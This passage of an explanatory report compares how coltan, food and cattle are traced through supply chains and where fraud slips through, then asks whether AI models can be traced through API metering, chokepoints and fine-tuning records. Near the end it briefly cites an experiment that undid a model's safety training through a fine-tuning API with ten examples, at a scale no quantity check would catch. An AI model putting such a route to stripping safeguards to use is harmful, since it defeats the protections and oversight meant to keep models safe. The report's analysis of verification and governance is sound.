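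Rwanda's official coltan exports grew more than two and a half times between 2021 and 2025. According to Zawya, officials and people in the industry attribute the growth in mineral exports to higher prices, new investment and more mechanised mining. Prices did rise, and higher prices do increase mining, but Rwanda doesn't publish each mine's output, so outsiders can't check how much of the growth came from its own mines.

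Global Witness tried to find out who had bought the Rubaya ore. Over a year, its researchers interviewed more than 70 people, including smugglers, and compared their accounts with customs records. They picked out shipments of Rwandan origin, standardised the spelling of company names, and removed duplicates where the same cargo was recorded at both Rwanda's border and the port. The customs records show who shipped coltan to whom but not which mine it came from, so Global Witness relied for that on the people who said they had sold it.

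The group says it has direct evidence that at least five of the seven largest exporters bought coltan from Rubaya, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Exporter | Main evidence that it bought Rubaya coltan | What ITSCI did |
|---|---|---|
| Kanzamin | Four traders and one of its own employees | Recorded incidents but did not suspend it |
| African Panther Resources | Two statements from traders, then interviews with three more | Suspended it in March 2025 and reinstated it three months later |
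| Boss Mining Solution | One trader, and a UN experts' report | Recorded incidents but did not suspend it |
| Philbert Trading Minerals | Two smugglers | Suspended it in November 2025 |
| Sunrise Metal Company | An offer to buy, made to an undercover researcher | Suspended it in April 2025 |

For Kanzamin, several people independently admitted taking part in an illegal trade, and the employee said the company had a small laboratory in Rubaya. Boss Mining was the first company the UN experts named as a buyer after the M23 took the area, according to *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*. The evidence against Sunrise is weaker. When a Global Witness researcher posed as a trader from Rubaya, Sunrise offered to buy the coltan and help with the border crossing. The offer suggests experience with smuggled ore but doesn't prove a purchase, and elsewhere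 in its report Global Witness says only that it suspects Sunrise.

African Panther has denied buying conflict coltan in the past. The other four didn't reply to Global Witness. Halcyon, a trading company in the United Arab Emirates that bought from Kanzamin, denies that the coltan came from Rubaya and objects that Global Witness has produced no evidence about any particular transaction. The objection is partly valid. The interviews make it likely that these exporters bought smuggled ore, but they don't establish how much they bought or which later shipments contained it.

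### How smuggled ore gets a genuine tag

Smugglers can pass off Congolese ore as Rwandan with genuine tags. Four traders told Global Witness that their coltan from Rubaya received real ITSCI tags. One explained that the exporter's staff come and tag it, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another said he could call the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. A third said he received his at Kibumba, on the Congolese side of the border, so that the bags already looked legal on the road to Kigali, Rwanda's capital.

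In at least two cases the buyers attached the tags themselves, although only government officials are supposed to do so. The fraud resembles the sale of genuine end-use certificates by corrupt officials. An inspector who looked up the tag number would find a valid entry naming a real Rwandan mine. Only someone who knew how much that mine had produced could tell that the entry was false.

ITSCI did notice some of these discrepancies. It recorded 70 incidents in 2025 involving implausible quantities or misused tags. When Space Mining, a smaller exporter, joined in 2024, ITSCI assessed that three of the exporter's four suppliers were offering far more ore than they were recorded as producing. ITSCI admitted the company anyway and suspended it in October 2025. Two traders said they had sold Rubaya coltan to the company in the meantime.

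ITSCI told Global Witness that the UN estimate of 120 tonnes smuggled per month looked questionable, because the amount of tantalum ore ITSCI tagged had risen by only about 300 tonnes between 2023 and 2024. At the UN's rate, smugglers would have brought in 960 tonnes between May and December alone. Global Witness answered that smuggling was already high before the M23 arrived, so Rubaya ore could have replaced ore smuggled in earlier. Some Rubaya ore may also have left Rwanda without appearing in its export figures, since other countries reported importing over 2,900 tonnes of Rwandan coltan in 2024, about 500 tonnes more than Rwanda reported exporting. But trade statistics from different countries rarely match, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

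ITSCI made a broader defence in *3T mineral flows from the Great Lakes Region* (July 2026). The exports it tagged in Rwanda fell by 11% in 2025, to 6,646 tonnes for the three minerals together, while Rwanda's official exports rose by a third, to 13,295 tonnes. ITSCI therefore tagged only about half of the total. It accepts that the risk of smuggling is high and that its own information is consistent with reports of more fraud in 2025, but it argues that the growth in exports took place outside its scheme.

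For the three minerals together, the figures support that argument, but tin accounts for most of the growth. A passage that ITSCI quotes from the UN Group of Experts on the DRC's *5 June 2026 letter from the Group of Experts* (2026) puts Rwanda's cassiterite exports at 7,700 tonnes in 2025, up from 4,859 the year before. ITSCI tagged only 3,326 tonnes of cassiterite. It tagged a much larger share of the coltan, the ore at issue in Rubaya:

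| Year | Official coltan exports, tonnes | Tagged by ITSCI, tonnes | Share tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,070 | 2,021 | 98% |
| 2024 | 2,384 | 2,354 | 99% |
| 2025 | 2,743 | About 2,040 | About 74% |

The official figures are from Rwanda's central bank, as reported by Global Witness, and the last tagged figure is calculated by subtracting the 316-tonne fall that ITSCI reports. ITSCI gives a smaller rise in official exports for 2025, which would put the share it tagged nearer 79%. Either way, ITSCI tagged nearly all of Rwanda's coltan in 2024, the year of the UN experts' estimate, and about three-quarters in 2025.

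A fall in tagged tonnage also can't show whether the ore in the remaining bags was Rwandan. Mine-by-mine production figures would help answer that. ITSCI says it checks plausibility at the mine level and considers the evidence there better than national totals. Global Witness asked for the data, but ITSCI declined, citing confidentiality.

### Moving to another scheme

ITSCI says it has suspended six exporters for failing to show that they had checked their sources. According to Global Witness, it reinstated two exporters it had suspended or expelled, one after only a few days. Suspension is the strongest penalty a private scheme has, but it works only if the exporter has no other way to sell its minerals.

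By 2025 exporters in Rwanda had an alternative to ITSCI, as Better Mining, a rival scheme run by the firm SLR Consulting, was expanding there. Philbert began working with Better Mining in November 2025, the same month that ITSCI suspended Philbert. Space Mining had joined in March, seven months before its own suspension. Global Witness's informants described selling Rubaya coltan to both companies in 2025, and Global Witness concludes that such ore probably entered Better Mining's scheme too.

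Sunrise seems to have continued its business through another company, Better Off Equipment & Solutions. Better Off started exporting when Sunrise stopped after its suspension in April 2025. It sold to three of Sunrise's former customers, and its corporate documents list the same address as Sunrise's. Better Off began working with Better Mining in April 2025, while Sunrise was still going through Better Mining's admission process in early 2026.

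Better Mining denies tagging conflict coltan. It says it vets companies before admitting them, monitors mines, controls the supply of tags and uses outside auditors. It also says Global Witness has not shown that any such ore entered its system. Better Mining doesn't publish its members' names or the risks it finds, so a buyer has little information about whether an exporter left another scheme while under suspicion. ITSCI publishes both, which is partly why so much of the public evidence concerns ITSCI.

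The UN experts wrote in 2025 that ITSCI had expelled Luna Smelter, a Rwandan tin smelter, for poor checks. Luna Smelter's *Public Statement on Incorrect Information in UN Group of Experts Report* says that the company resigned voluntarily and announced this in June 2024. Luna Smelter now relies on its own system, as some other companies in Rwanda do. Global Witness thinks such systems probably involve even less independent oversight than ITSCI.

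A second tagging scheme creates a further problem, even when both schemes are run honestly. A mine that can produce ten tonnes a month could sell ten tonnes under each scheme, twice its capacity, without either scheme noticing. In 2025, ITSCI stopped supplying tags to several mining companies because they were using more than one scheme without adequate controls. It resumes supplies only after agreeing controls with the company. ITSCI says these stoppages contributed to the fall in its tagged exports.

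### What a smelter's auditor can't see

RMI's auditors passed all eight smelters in 2024 or 2025. Seven of the audits covered at least part of the period when the M23 held Rubaya. Global Witness believes at least four of the eight smelters probably processed coltan linked to the conflict.

Auditors examine a smelter's procedures and documents, including its assessment of whether each mine could have produced the ore it sold. But they usually don't know what other smelters bought from the same mine. Suppose a mine that can produce ten tonnes a month is recorded as selling eight tonnes in one month to each of three smelters. Each purchase looks reasonable, but the total is 24 tonnes, so at least 14 came from somewhere else. An auditor would need all three smelters' records to notice.

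RMI calls the claim that its audits can't ensure conflict-free smelters unfounded. It says much of the evidence predates the escalation of the war. It also says ore can take a long time to reach a smelter, more than 12 months in at least one case, so an audit may not yet cover a shipment that appears in the trade data. Ore shipped in late 2024, for example, might properly belong to a 2026 audit. RMI offers this delay as a reason why auditors may have classed two smelters as buying only from low-risk areas when customs data showed purchases from Rwanda. But it wouldn't identify the delayed shipment, and the delay doesn't solve the problem that auditors lack the other smelters' records.

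Companies further along the chain still rely heavily on the audits. Samsung, citing the RMI audit, told Global Witness that it had reviewed its dealings with one of the four smelters, Ningxia Orient Tantalum Industry, and had no concerns. The European Union recognised RMI's programme in 2025, so importers can use it to show that they have met their duties under EU law. A phone maker can therefore take an auditor's finding that a smelter follows certain procedures as an assurance about the metal.

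Apple, by contrast, told suppliers as the fighting spread that their smelters must stop buying the three minerals and gold from Congo and Rwanda, because it feared that the industry's certification schemes could no longer do the necessary checks. That instruction also depends on tracing, since a smelter can comply only if it knows where its ore came from.

### Testing the ore

Germany developed a chemical test for the 3T minerals, called the analytical fingerprint, that could expose false papers. Ore from different deposits formed under different conditions, so it contains different mixtures of elements, some in tiny amounts. Geologists collect reference samples from known mines. A laboratory then compares grains from a shipment with the samples from the mine named on the papers. If they don't match, the papers are probably wrong, regardless of the tag number. The test can catch a false declaration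 even if it can't identify the true source.

The method requires good reference samples, and two neighbouring mines in the same rock may be hard to tell apart. A small amount of smuggled ore blended into a large local batch is harder to detect than a bag of pure Rubaya coltan. The method also relies on someone taking the sample honestly, before the ore is smelted.

Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply the test, according to a natural resources expert involved in the matter whom Global Witness interviewed. The government questioned the test's reliability, although Global Witness says it is widely accepted as precise. The account of the refusal comes from one unnamed person, but it fits with UN experts' report that Rwanda opposed a regional inquiry into smuggling. Global Witness adds that nobody has ever used the tool for its intended purpose, although it cost millions of dollars to develop.

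Halcyon and one of its Congolese suppliers, SOGECOM, both cite their own fingerprinting in denying that they bought Rubaya coltan in recent years. A test that a buyer arranges is weaker evidence than one in which an independent inspector chooses which bags to test.

Exporters already pay for a cruder check, which measures how much tantalum the ore contains. Global Witness saw one sample that the testing company Alex Stewart International had rated at over 41% tantalum, much more than Rwandan coltan typically contains. A reading that high should prompt questions about where the ore came from. Alex Stewart said it was unable to comment. A smuggler could lower the reading by mixing in poorer local ore, so a normal reading would be weak evidence that the ore was local.

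### What manufacturers reported to the SEC

The SEC adopted its conflict minerals rule in 2012, and companies filed the first reports in 2014. A company covered by the rule must make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" into the minerals in its products. Depending on what it finds, it may also have to do due diligence, a closer investigation of the minerals' source and chain of custody. It can comply with the rule and still report that it doesn't know where its minerals came from.

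The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, drew a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 conflict minerals reports that companies filed in 2023. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) estimates that 63% of companies reached a preliminary view of their minerals' origin after an initial inquiry. Of the companies that then performed due diligence, 62% said they couldn't determine the source. The usual margin of error for a sample of 100 is about nine percentage points either way, and it is wider for the 62% because only some of the sampled companies performed due diligence.

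These were also the companies' own statements. A manufacturer that named a country might have relied on a smelter's audit that itself relied on tags attached to smuggled ore. The 38% or so that didn't report failure may therefore include companies that were wrong about the source.

GAO also tested whether the rule had made eastern Congo safer, which the SEC says was Congress's purpose. It used statistical models to compare violence across districts between July 2004 and December 2022, allowing for factors such as mineral prices and the location of mines. It found no evidence that the rule had reduced the occurrence or level of violence, but the rule was associated with a spread of violence, particularly around small informal gold mines. GAO thinks this may be partly because armed groups fought harder for gold, which is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals. For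 the neighbouring countries, GAO used data from other poor countries to estimate what would have happened without the rule, and found no change in the number of violent events.

The SEC disagreed with some of GAO's findings and raised concerns about its methods and analyses. GAO made some adjustments, which it says did not materially affect the results. Because many things drive the wars in eastern Congo, a statistical association can't fully isolate the rule's effect. The Congolese data also end before the M23 captured Rubaya. Even accurate tracing of tantalum might not have reduced the violence if armed groups could earn as much from gold.

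The experts and industry representatives whom GAO interviewed did credit the rule with encouraging companies to track their minerals' chain of custody and report more about it. GAO's 2024 report was the last that the law required, so its estimates stop with the 2023 filings. In their 2024 reports to the SEC, Apple and some other companies stopped naming the smelters in their supply chains. Outsiders had used those names to connect a finished product with a particular shipment of ore.

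## How is food traced, and how does fraud get through?

Food tracing is mainly used to get unsafe food off the shelves. A dairy that has shipped contaminated cheese usually wants it back as much as the authorities do, so lawmakers have largely relied on firms to keep simple records and hand them over.

The European Union's basic rule for tracing food, Article 18 of Regulation 178/2002, requires every food business to be able to identify whoever supplied it with a food, an animal or an ingredient, and every business it has supplied. It must give the authorities this information on demand, but shops don't have to record which consumers they sell to. The rule, usually called "one step back, one step forward", followed a run of food crises in the 1990s, above all BSE ("mad cow disease"), according to a briefing by the law firm William Fry, *Traceability in the Food Chain* (2013).

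Suppose a factory buys beef from a meat trader and sells lasagne to a supermarket. If the lasagne makes people ill, an inspector can trace the beef back from the supermarket to the factory, then to the trader and the slaughterhouse. No firm has to reveal its suppliers to its customers. But the inspector has to ask each firm in turn, and one firm with poor records can end the search.

Article 18 also doesn't require the factory to record which delivery of beef went into which batch of lasagne. If the factory had three suppliers that week, the inspector has to follow all three. With three suppliers at each of four stages, there could be 3⁴ = 81 possible sources.

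### A lot code that travels with the food

American firms have had to keep similar one-step records since 2005. Section 204 of the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to mandate additional records for high-risk foods, and FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* sets out what firms must keep. The rule covers fresh cucumbers, soft cheese and shell eggs, among other foods.

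Firms must make a record at each "critical tracking event": harvesting, cooling, initial packing, the first receipt of fish on land, shipping, receiving and transformation (processing or mixing the food, or changing its packaging). Each event has its own required facts, called "key data elements", such as the quantity, the date, and where the food left from and arrived.

A traceability lot code connects these records. The firm that first packs a vegetable assigns the code, and every later record must include it. A distributor that only ships the food may not replace the code. A firm that transforms the food assigns a new code and records which lots it used.

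Suppose a packer labels a batch of cucumbers C-417, and the distributor and a salad maker record the same code. The salad maker slices the cucumbers into a salad, labels the salad S-12 and notes that it contains C-417. If S-12 makes people ill, investigators can trace C-417 to its packer without considering every cucumber the salad maker bought that month. They can also look for other products containing C-417. Similarly, a fine-tuned model would get a new identifier and a record of the exact version of its base model.

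During an outbreak, firms generally have to give the FDA a sortable spreadsheet of the relevant records within 24 hours. Growers must also keep a map of their fields with coordinates. But the rule doesn't cover sales to consumers, so the records stop at the shop.

The FDA isn't enforcing the rule yet. Firms originally had until 20 January 2026 to comply. In August 2025, the FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* proposed a 30-month extension because of concerns about how much time firms would need. Congress then directed the agency not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028, and the FDA intends to follow that directive.

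### Four ways to handle certified goods

A lot code helps someone find a batch, but a buyer of sustainable palm oil wants to know how the certified oil on the invoice relates to the oil in the tank. ISO 22095, an international standard from 2020, defines several possible relationships, called chain-of-custody models. The four best known differ in how much mixing they allow.

Suppose a refinery receives 1,000 tonnes of palm oil in a month. Certified plantation A supplied 60 tonnes and certified plantation B supplied 40. The other 900 tonnes are uncertified. Ignoring losses in processing, the models work as follows:

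| Model | What happens to the oil | What the seller can claim | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | The refinery keeps A's oil, B's oil and the rest in separate tanks | 60 tonnes from A and 40 from B | Certified oil from a known plantation |
| Segregated | It mixes A's oil with B's but keeps both away from the rest | 100 certified tonnes | Certified oil from A, B or both |
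| Mass balance | It mixes all 1,000 tonnes | 100 tonnes sold with a mass-balance claim | Mixed oil, on average 10% certified |
| Book and claim | The plantations sell credits for 100 tonnes separately, and the refinery sells all the oil as ordinary | Credits for 100 tonnes | A credit, with oil bought anywhere |

The standard also describes controlled blending, in which a firm mixes certified and other material in a known proportion and states that proportion.

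Mass balance is cheaper than segregation because the refinery doesn't need separate tanks and pipes, and the certified plantations can still earn a premium. An auditor can also easily spot a problem if the refinery bought 100 tonnes of certified oil but sold 130 tonnes as certified. But even with perfect accounts, a buyer can't know whether a particular tonne came from a certified plantation. With book and claim, the buyer's oil may never have been on the same continent as the oil that earned the credit.

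### How often does tracing find the source?

The inspector general of the US health department tested the older one-step records in *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009). Staff bought 40 food products from different shops and tried to trace each one back to the farm or the border.

Five of the 40 products could be traced through every stage. For another 31, only the firms that had probably handled the product could be identified. Most of those firms had no lot numbers in their records, so they could only estimate which deliveries might have included it. One storage company had to list every farm that had supplied wheat in the previous harvest season to account for one bag of flour. For the remaining four products, at least one firm gave no information about possible sources.

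Of the 118 food facilities involved, 70 failed to provide all the contact details that the law required. A quarter of the managers who answered the question, and half of the shop managers among them, didn't know about the requirement. Some had to search through paper files, or through separate computer systems for suppliers and deliveries. These problems were enough to make tracing fail even without fraud. Section 204 addresses several of them, particularly by extending lot codes to distributors and shops, but nobody can yet judge how well it works across the industry.

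More recent evidence comes from outbreaks, although solving them depends on more than records. Investigators also interview patients and compare the genes of bacteria. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts an outbreak as solved if investigators identify a confirmed or suspected source. CDC's *Summary of Possible Multistate Enteric (Intestinal) Disease Outbreaks in 2022* reports that they solved 46 of 79 multistate outbreaks, or 58%. The share rose to 60% in 2023 and to 73%, or 45 of 62, in 2024, according to CDC's *Summary of Possible Multistate Enteric (Intestinal) Disease Outbreaks in 2024*.

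The rise is encouraging, but 17 of the 45 sources in 2024 were only suspected, so investigators confirmed a source in 28 of the 62 outbreaks, or 45%. The figures also include outbreaks in which people caught the illness from animals, mostly backyard poultry. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Food Traceability Rule* mentions at least ten food investigations, covering at least 300 sick people, in which nobody had identified the food.

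Much of the delay comes before investigators check any company's records. *Lessons Learned from a Decade of Investigations*, a study of *E. coli* outbreaks linked to leafy greens in the United States and Canada, reports a 22-day lag in identifying an outbreak, but leafy greens keep for only 12 to 16 days. By the time investigators start, people have usually eaten the lettuce or thrown it away, and the packaging is gone too. Patients then have to remember what they bought, and even a perfect lot code can't help much if investigators don't know which lot to look up.

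The same problem affects warnings. FDA's *CORE 2024 Annual Report* lists 20 investigations in which the agency linked a product to illnesses. In nine, it issued no public advisory, typically because it had no useful advice, for instance when the product was no longer on sale.

Poor records can still cause delays later. In a 2011 outbreak, investigators traced romaine lettuce from a supermarket chain's salad bars and a Minnesota university campus to a single lot from one farm. A distributor that served a Missouri campus had also received the lot, but its records couldn't show whether any of it had gone to that campus, according to *Outbreak of Shiga Toxin-Producing Escherichia coli (STEC) O157:H7*. *Regulatory responses to foodborne illness outbreaks in the United States* reports that the time needed to work out where the food had gone affected the size and length of recalls after outbreaks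 linked to Boar's Head deli meat and Taylor Farms onions.

Two cases from 2024 show how records and laboratory tests can each succeed where the other fails. The FDA had investigated a *Listeria* outbreak in 2018 and again in 2021, but patients' accounts pointed only to queso fresco and similar cheeses, not to a brand. In January 2024 Hawaii's health department tested a cheese from Rizo-López Foods and found *Listeria* genetically related to a sample from a patient who fell ill in 2014. Inspectors then found the outbreak strain at the company's California plant, and the company recalled dairy products sold under 19 brands.

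After an *E. coli* outbreak, investigators used purchase and delivery records to trace carrots to a common supplier, Grimmway Farms. Samples from the farm contained *E. coli*, but not the outbreak strain, so the FDA relied on the records and patients' accounts to name the carrots as the likely source. The recall extended to 20 brands, and the company notified its customers abroad.

The added benefit of a fuller tracing system is uncertain. In its economic analysis of section 204, the FDA estimated the health benefits at $780 million a year, with a range of $59 million to $2.2 billion.

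### Horsemeat sold as beef

In all those investigations, most of the firms had reason to help. The horsemeat case began with tests that no seller had asked for. In late 2012 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland bought cheap beef products from supermarkets and had laboratories check their DNA. It announced in January 2013 that 10 of 27 burgers contained horse DNA and 23 contained pig DNA. Most of the 10 had only traces of horse, but in one Tesco burger horsemeat amounted to 29% of the beef content.

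Retailers and manufacturers across Europe then tested their own products. In February Findus found that the meat in some of its frozen beef lasagne was up to 100% horse. Findus had bought the lasagne from Comigel, a French company with a factory in Luxembourg. Comigel had bought the meat from Spanghero, a processor in southern France. Spanghero had bought it through Draap Trading, a Cyprus-registered company run by a Dutch trader, Jan Fasen. "Draap" is *paard*, the Dutch word for horse, spelled backwards. The meat came from Romanian slaughterhouses.

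Romanian authorities said the slaughterhouses had sold the meat as horse. French investigators concluded that it had reached Spanghero under a customs code for horsemeat and left with beef labels. They also thought the low price should have made the company suspicious. The French government estimated that Spanghero had sold about 750 tonnes of the meat in six months. In 2019 a Paris court convicted four people, including Fasen and a former Spanghero manager, and sentenced Fasen to two years in prison.

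One-step records worked reasonably well once the test results were known. The French government publicly accused Spanghero about a week after Findus announced its findings. *Food traceability*, an explainer from the European Food Information Council (Eufic), rightly cites the affair as evidence that tracing systems help find the source of a fraud. But the same records had accompanied the meat for months without revealing the fraud, because Comigel could correctly name its supplier without knowing which animal the meat came from.

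The European Commission then organised tests in every member state. Of 4,144 samples of products sold as beef, 193 (just under 5%) contained horse DNA.

### Ordinary grain sold as organic

A DNA test can distinguish horse meat from beef, but organic corn can be genetically identical to ordinary corn and differ only in how the farmer grew it. Buyers have paid roughly twice the ordinary price for organic animal feed, so anyone who can change the paperwork can make a large profit.

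Randy Constant, a farmer and grain dealer from Missouri, had organic certification for some of his land. From 2010 to 2017 he sold ordinary grain as organic, some of it mixed with certified grain. According to prosecutors, he sold more than 11.5 million bushels for at least $142 million, and more than 90% of that grain wasn't organic. In 2016 he supplied about 7% of the corn and 8% of the soybeans sold as organic in the United States. Farmers fed most of it to chickens and cattle, then sold the eggs, meat and milk as organic without knowing the feed wasn't.

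His certificate was real, and each buyer could correctly record him as the supplier. It covered his fields and crops but didn't limit how much grain he could sell under it. A laboratory test reportedly found genetically modified material, which organic rules forbid, in soybeans he was offering as organic, and a complaint reached the US Department of Agriculture. He stayed in business for years afterwards. Federal agents eventually built a criminal case, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2018. A judge sentenced him to just over ten years in prison.

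Comparing his total sales with his land could have exposed the scheme sooner, just as pooling smelters' records could expose a mine that sells more than it can produce. If good organic land yields 120 bushels of corn an acre, a farmer with 3,000 certified acres can produce about 360,000 bushels a year, so sales of a million bushels would reveal the fraud. Since March 2024, stricter American rules have required organic inspectors to make this comparison and to trace sample products back through the records. Inspectors call the comparison a "mass-balance audit", which checks quantities and doesn't permit mixing.

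### Cattle moved between ranches in Brazil

A calf in the Brazilian Amazon may be born on one ranch, grow on a second and fatten on a third. In 2009 large meatpackers began signing agreements with federal prosecutors and the campaign group Greenpeace not to buy cattle from illegally deforested land. For years they mainly checked the last ranch, which sold them the cattle.

A rancher with illegally cleared land can therefore send cattle to a ranch with a clean record, which sells them to the meatpacker. Sometimes the same person owns both ranches. The cattle may stay at the second ranch for months or only pass through it on paper.

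Brazilian authorities introduced animal transit permits to control disease, and each official movement of animals requires one. The permit lists the origin, the destination, and the number, sex and age group of the animals. In this kind of laundering, the permits are often accurate. The meatpacker sees the permit for the journey from the clean ranch, but the permit for the previous journey is in a state database that the meatpacker may not be able to access.

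Investigators have exposed the practice by connecting the permits. They find the boundaries of the ranches named on the permits in Brazil's rural land register, then compare those boundaries with satellite images of forest loss and maps of protected areas. In 2020 Amnesty International described a farmer in the state of Rondônia who had one ranch inside a protected reserve and another outside it. Twice in 2019, the farmer registered a transfer of cattle from the first ranch to the second, then minutes later registered another from the second ranch to JBS, the world's largest meat company. Each time, the two transfers listed the same number of animals of each sex and age group. JBS said it did not buy from farms involved in illegal grazing in protected areas.

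Permits issued minutes apart for matching groups are strong evidence that the animals were the same. If the animals had stayed at the second ranch for six months and mixed with its herd, the permits alone couldn't have shown which ones later went to JBS. Tracing them would have required a numbered ear tag on each animal. A federal plan launched in December 2024 aims to identify every animal in the national herd individually by the end of 2032.

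### What tests and quantity checks add

Records are useful in a recall because firms have no reason to falsify them and usually want to correct their mistakes. But a fraudster writes records that agree with each other, so an inspector who checks an invoice against a delivery note will find nothing wrong, even with lot codes at every stage. Catching the fraud requires evidence from outside the seller's records, such as the food itself or how much the land that supposedly grew it can produce.

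Laboratory tests can identify a species from its DNA and detect residue from a forbidden pesticide. Some compare chemical traces in the food with samples from known regions, much as the geochemical test for ore does. Yet a test may miss pesticide sprayed months before harvest, and no test of a steak can show whether forest was cleared to produce it. Testers also have to know what to look for, and before 2013 few food companies looked for horse DNA in beef.

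Quantity checks work even when the goods look identical, as long as someone can see all the sales, but they miss fraud that fits within a seller's spare capacity. A purchasing protocol backed by federal prosecutors in the Brazilian Amazon treats sales of more than three head of cattle per hectare per year as a warning sign. A 200-hectare ranch could therefore sell 600 animals a year without exceeding the limit. If it sold 1,500, a meatpacker would have good reason to ask where they came from. But a ranch of that size that raised only 300 could launder another 300 undetected by this check.

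### The EU deforestation rule

The EU has tried to combine records with outside evidence in a rule covering cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood. The company that first places a product on the EU market must file a statement with the coordinates of every plot of land the commodity came from. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Implementation of the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), the coordinates must follow the boundary of any plot larger than four hectares, but smaller plots need only a single point. Small farms and foresters that sell directly may be able to give a postal address instead. Officials can compare the locations with satellite images to see whether anyone has cleared forest there since 31 December 2020.

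For cattle, the statement must give a geolocation point for every establishment that has held the animals. The law requires it to include a ranch in a reserve even if the cattle later moved to a compliant ranch. The importer must also verify the locations, although it may rely on earlier ranchers to supply them.

Companies further down the chain record only their direct suppliers and business customers, and keep those details for five years, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*.

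The rule forbids mass balance that mixes compliant goods with goods of unknown origin or from deforested land. Suppose the refinery's 100 certified tonnes also met the EU rule, and nobody knew where the other 900 came from. The refinery could mix the oil from plantations A and B and sell it in the EU, but if it added any of the 900 tonnes, it couldn't sell any of the mixture there. If a shipment came from several hundred known plots and one had been deforested after 2020, the whole batch would be illegal unless the importer could separate that plot's oil.

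After repeated delays, the rule is due to apply to large and medium companies from 30 December 2026. Micro and small timber businesses have the same deadline, while other micro and small enterprises have until 30 June 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation*. At the end of October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave the December date. In July the Commission also adopted a measure to remove leather from the list of covered products and add soluble coffee and some palm oil derivatives. The additions would apply from 30 December 2027. The measure then went to the European Parliament and Council for two months of scrutiny, according to the European Commission's *EUDR* (2026).

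A satellite image can show that a declared plot is still free of deforestation, but not that the oil came from it. A dishonest trader could attach the plot's coordinates to oil from somewhere else. Oil palms yield very roughly three to four tonnes of oil per hectare a year, so a statement attributing 1,000 tonnes to a 50-hectare plot should look suspicious. A statement for 150 tonnes wouldn't, even if half the oil came from cleared forest. All the statements go into one EU information system, so officials could add up what different importers claim to have bought from the same plots. They would still miss whatever those plantations sold outside the EU.

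## What conditions does tracing depend on, and do AI models meet them?

Export control, mineral schemes and food tracing often fail in similar ways. Smugglers put a real serial number on a dummy server or a real tag on a bag of smuggled ore, and a farmer sells more organic grain than his land could grow. Together, the three systems suggest five conditions that tracing depends on:

- The thing carries an identifier that stays with it from one owner to the next.
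- Someone can compare quantities at different stages and notice a shortage or a surplus.
- Nearly all of the supply passes through a few firms at some stage, called a chokepoint.
- An inspector can test the thing itself without relying on the seller's papers.
- An authority is able and willing to act on the results.

None of the three systems fully meets all five.

| Condition | Export control | Minerals | Food |
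|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial numbers, though smugglers can move the labels | Numbered tags, until the ore reaches a smelter | Lot codes, if every firm copies them |
| Quantity | Items delivered against items on site | Ore sold against what the mine can produce, but buyers don't pool their records | Sales against purchases, or against the size of the farm |
| Chokepoint | A few chip makers and distributors, but many resellers | Smelters | Large processors in some trades, such as meatpackers |
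| Independent test | Inspecting the goods or switching them on | A chemical test that nobody has used as intended | DNA and residue tests, satellite images |
| Authority | Governments, with few inspectors | Mostly private schemes, which exporters can leave for a rival | Food regulators, usually with the firms' help |

A recall can succeed without all five, but catching a smuggler usually takes a quantity check or a test.

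Random selection can also make hiding harder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors pick exported chips at random and trace each one through all its documents, from the manufacturer to the data centre that received it. The paper compares this to certification schemes for sustainable commodities. Because the checks are random, a smuggler can't avoid them by looking respectable, but the documents may still be false.

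### Models that stay on a host's servers

With API access, every request passes through the host's servers. Hosts generally charge by the token, a chunk of text such as a short word or part of a longer one, so they count the tokens going in and out. The count is automatic, and the host has a financial reason to get it right, so its data are much better than those of a mineral scheme.

These counts allow a check similar to the mass-balance audits of organic farms. Suppose a note-taking app needs 4,000 tokens for each doctor's visit, and the cloud company bills the app's maker for 40 million tokens in a month, enough for 10,000 visits. If the clinics using the app recorded only 2,000 visits, something else used 32 million tokens, perhaps another product or a hidden reseller. But the cloud company would need the clinics' figures to notice this, and it would probably miss a hidden user who added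 only a few per cent to the total.

The supply of models is also fairly concentrated. Cen and colleagues recorded business relationships involving models among 1,204 companies, and the best-connected 10% of companies accounted for about 85% of those relationships. The figure is based on publicly reported relationships rather than sales or requests, so it is only a rough sign of a chokepoint.

The US government used this chokepoint in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June, and the company disabled both models for every customer in response. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that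 the public got Fable 5 back 18 days later.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, Anthropic shut everyone out because it couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice. They draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who write that a state at the hub of a network can cut others off or monitor the traffic. Cutting users off took about a day, but monitoring was harder because a request doesn't show the sender's nationality, even though Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable. An API host can reliably identify the account and the model version, but often not the end user.

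The host also can't track an answer after it leaves the server. A customer can train another model on many answers, a process called distillation, and the host can't count requests to that second model.

When a customer fine-tunes a model on a host's servers, the records are even better because the host also receives the training data. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests borrowing from the EU's food rule by requiring firms that modify a model to record the original model and their changes. For a hosted fine-tune, the host already has most of that information.

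Those records may not reveal a dangerous change, though. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training through OpenAI's API with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. A job that small wouldn't stand out in any comparison of quantities. To detect the change, someone has to test the fine-tuned model, and the host can do this because it holds the weights.

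### Copies leave nothing missing

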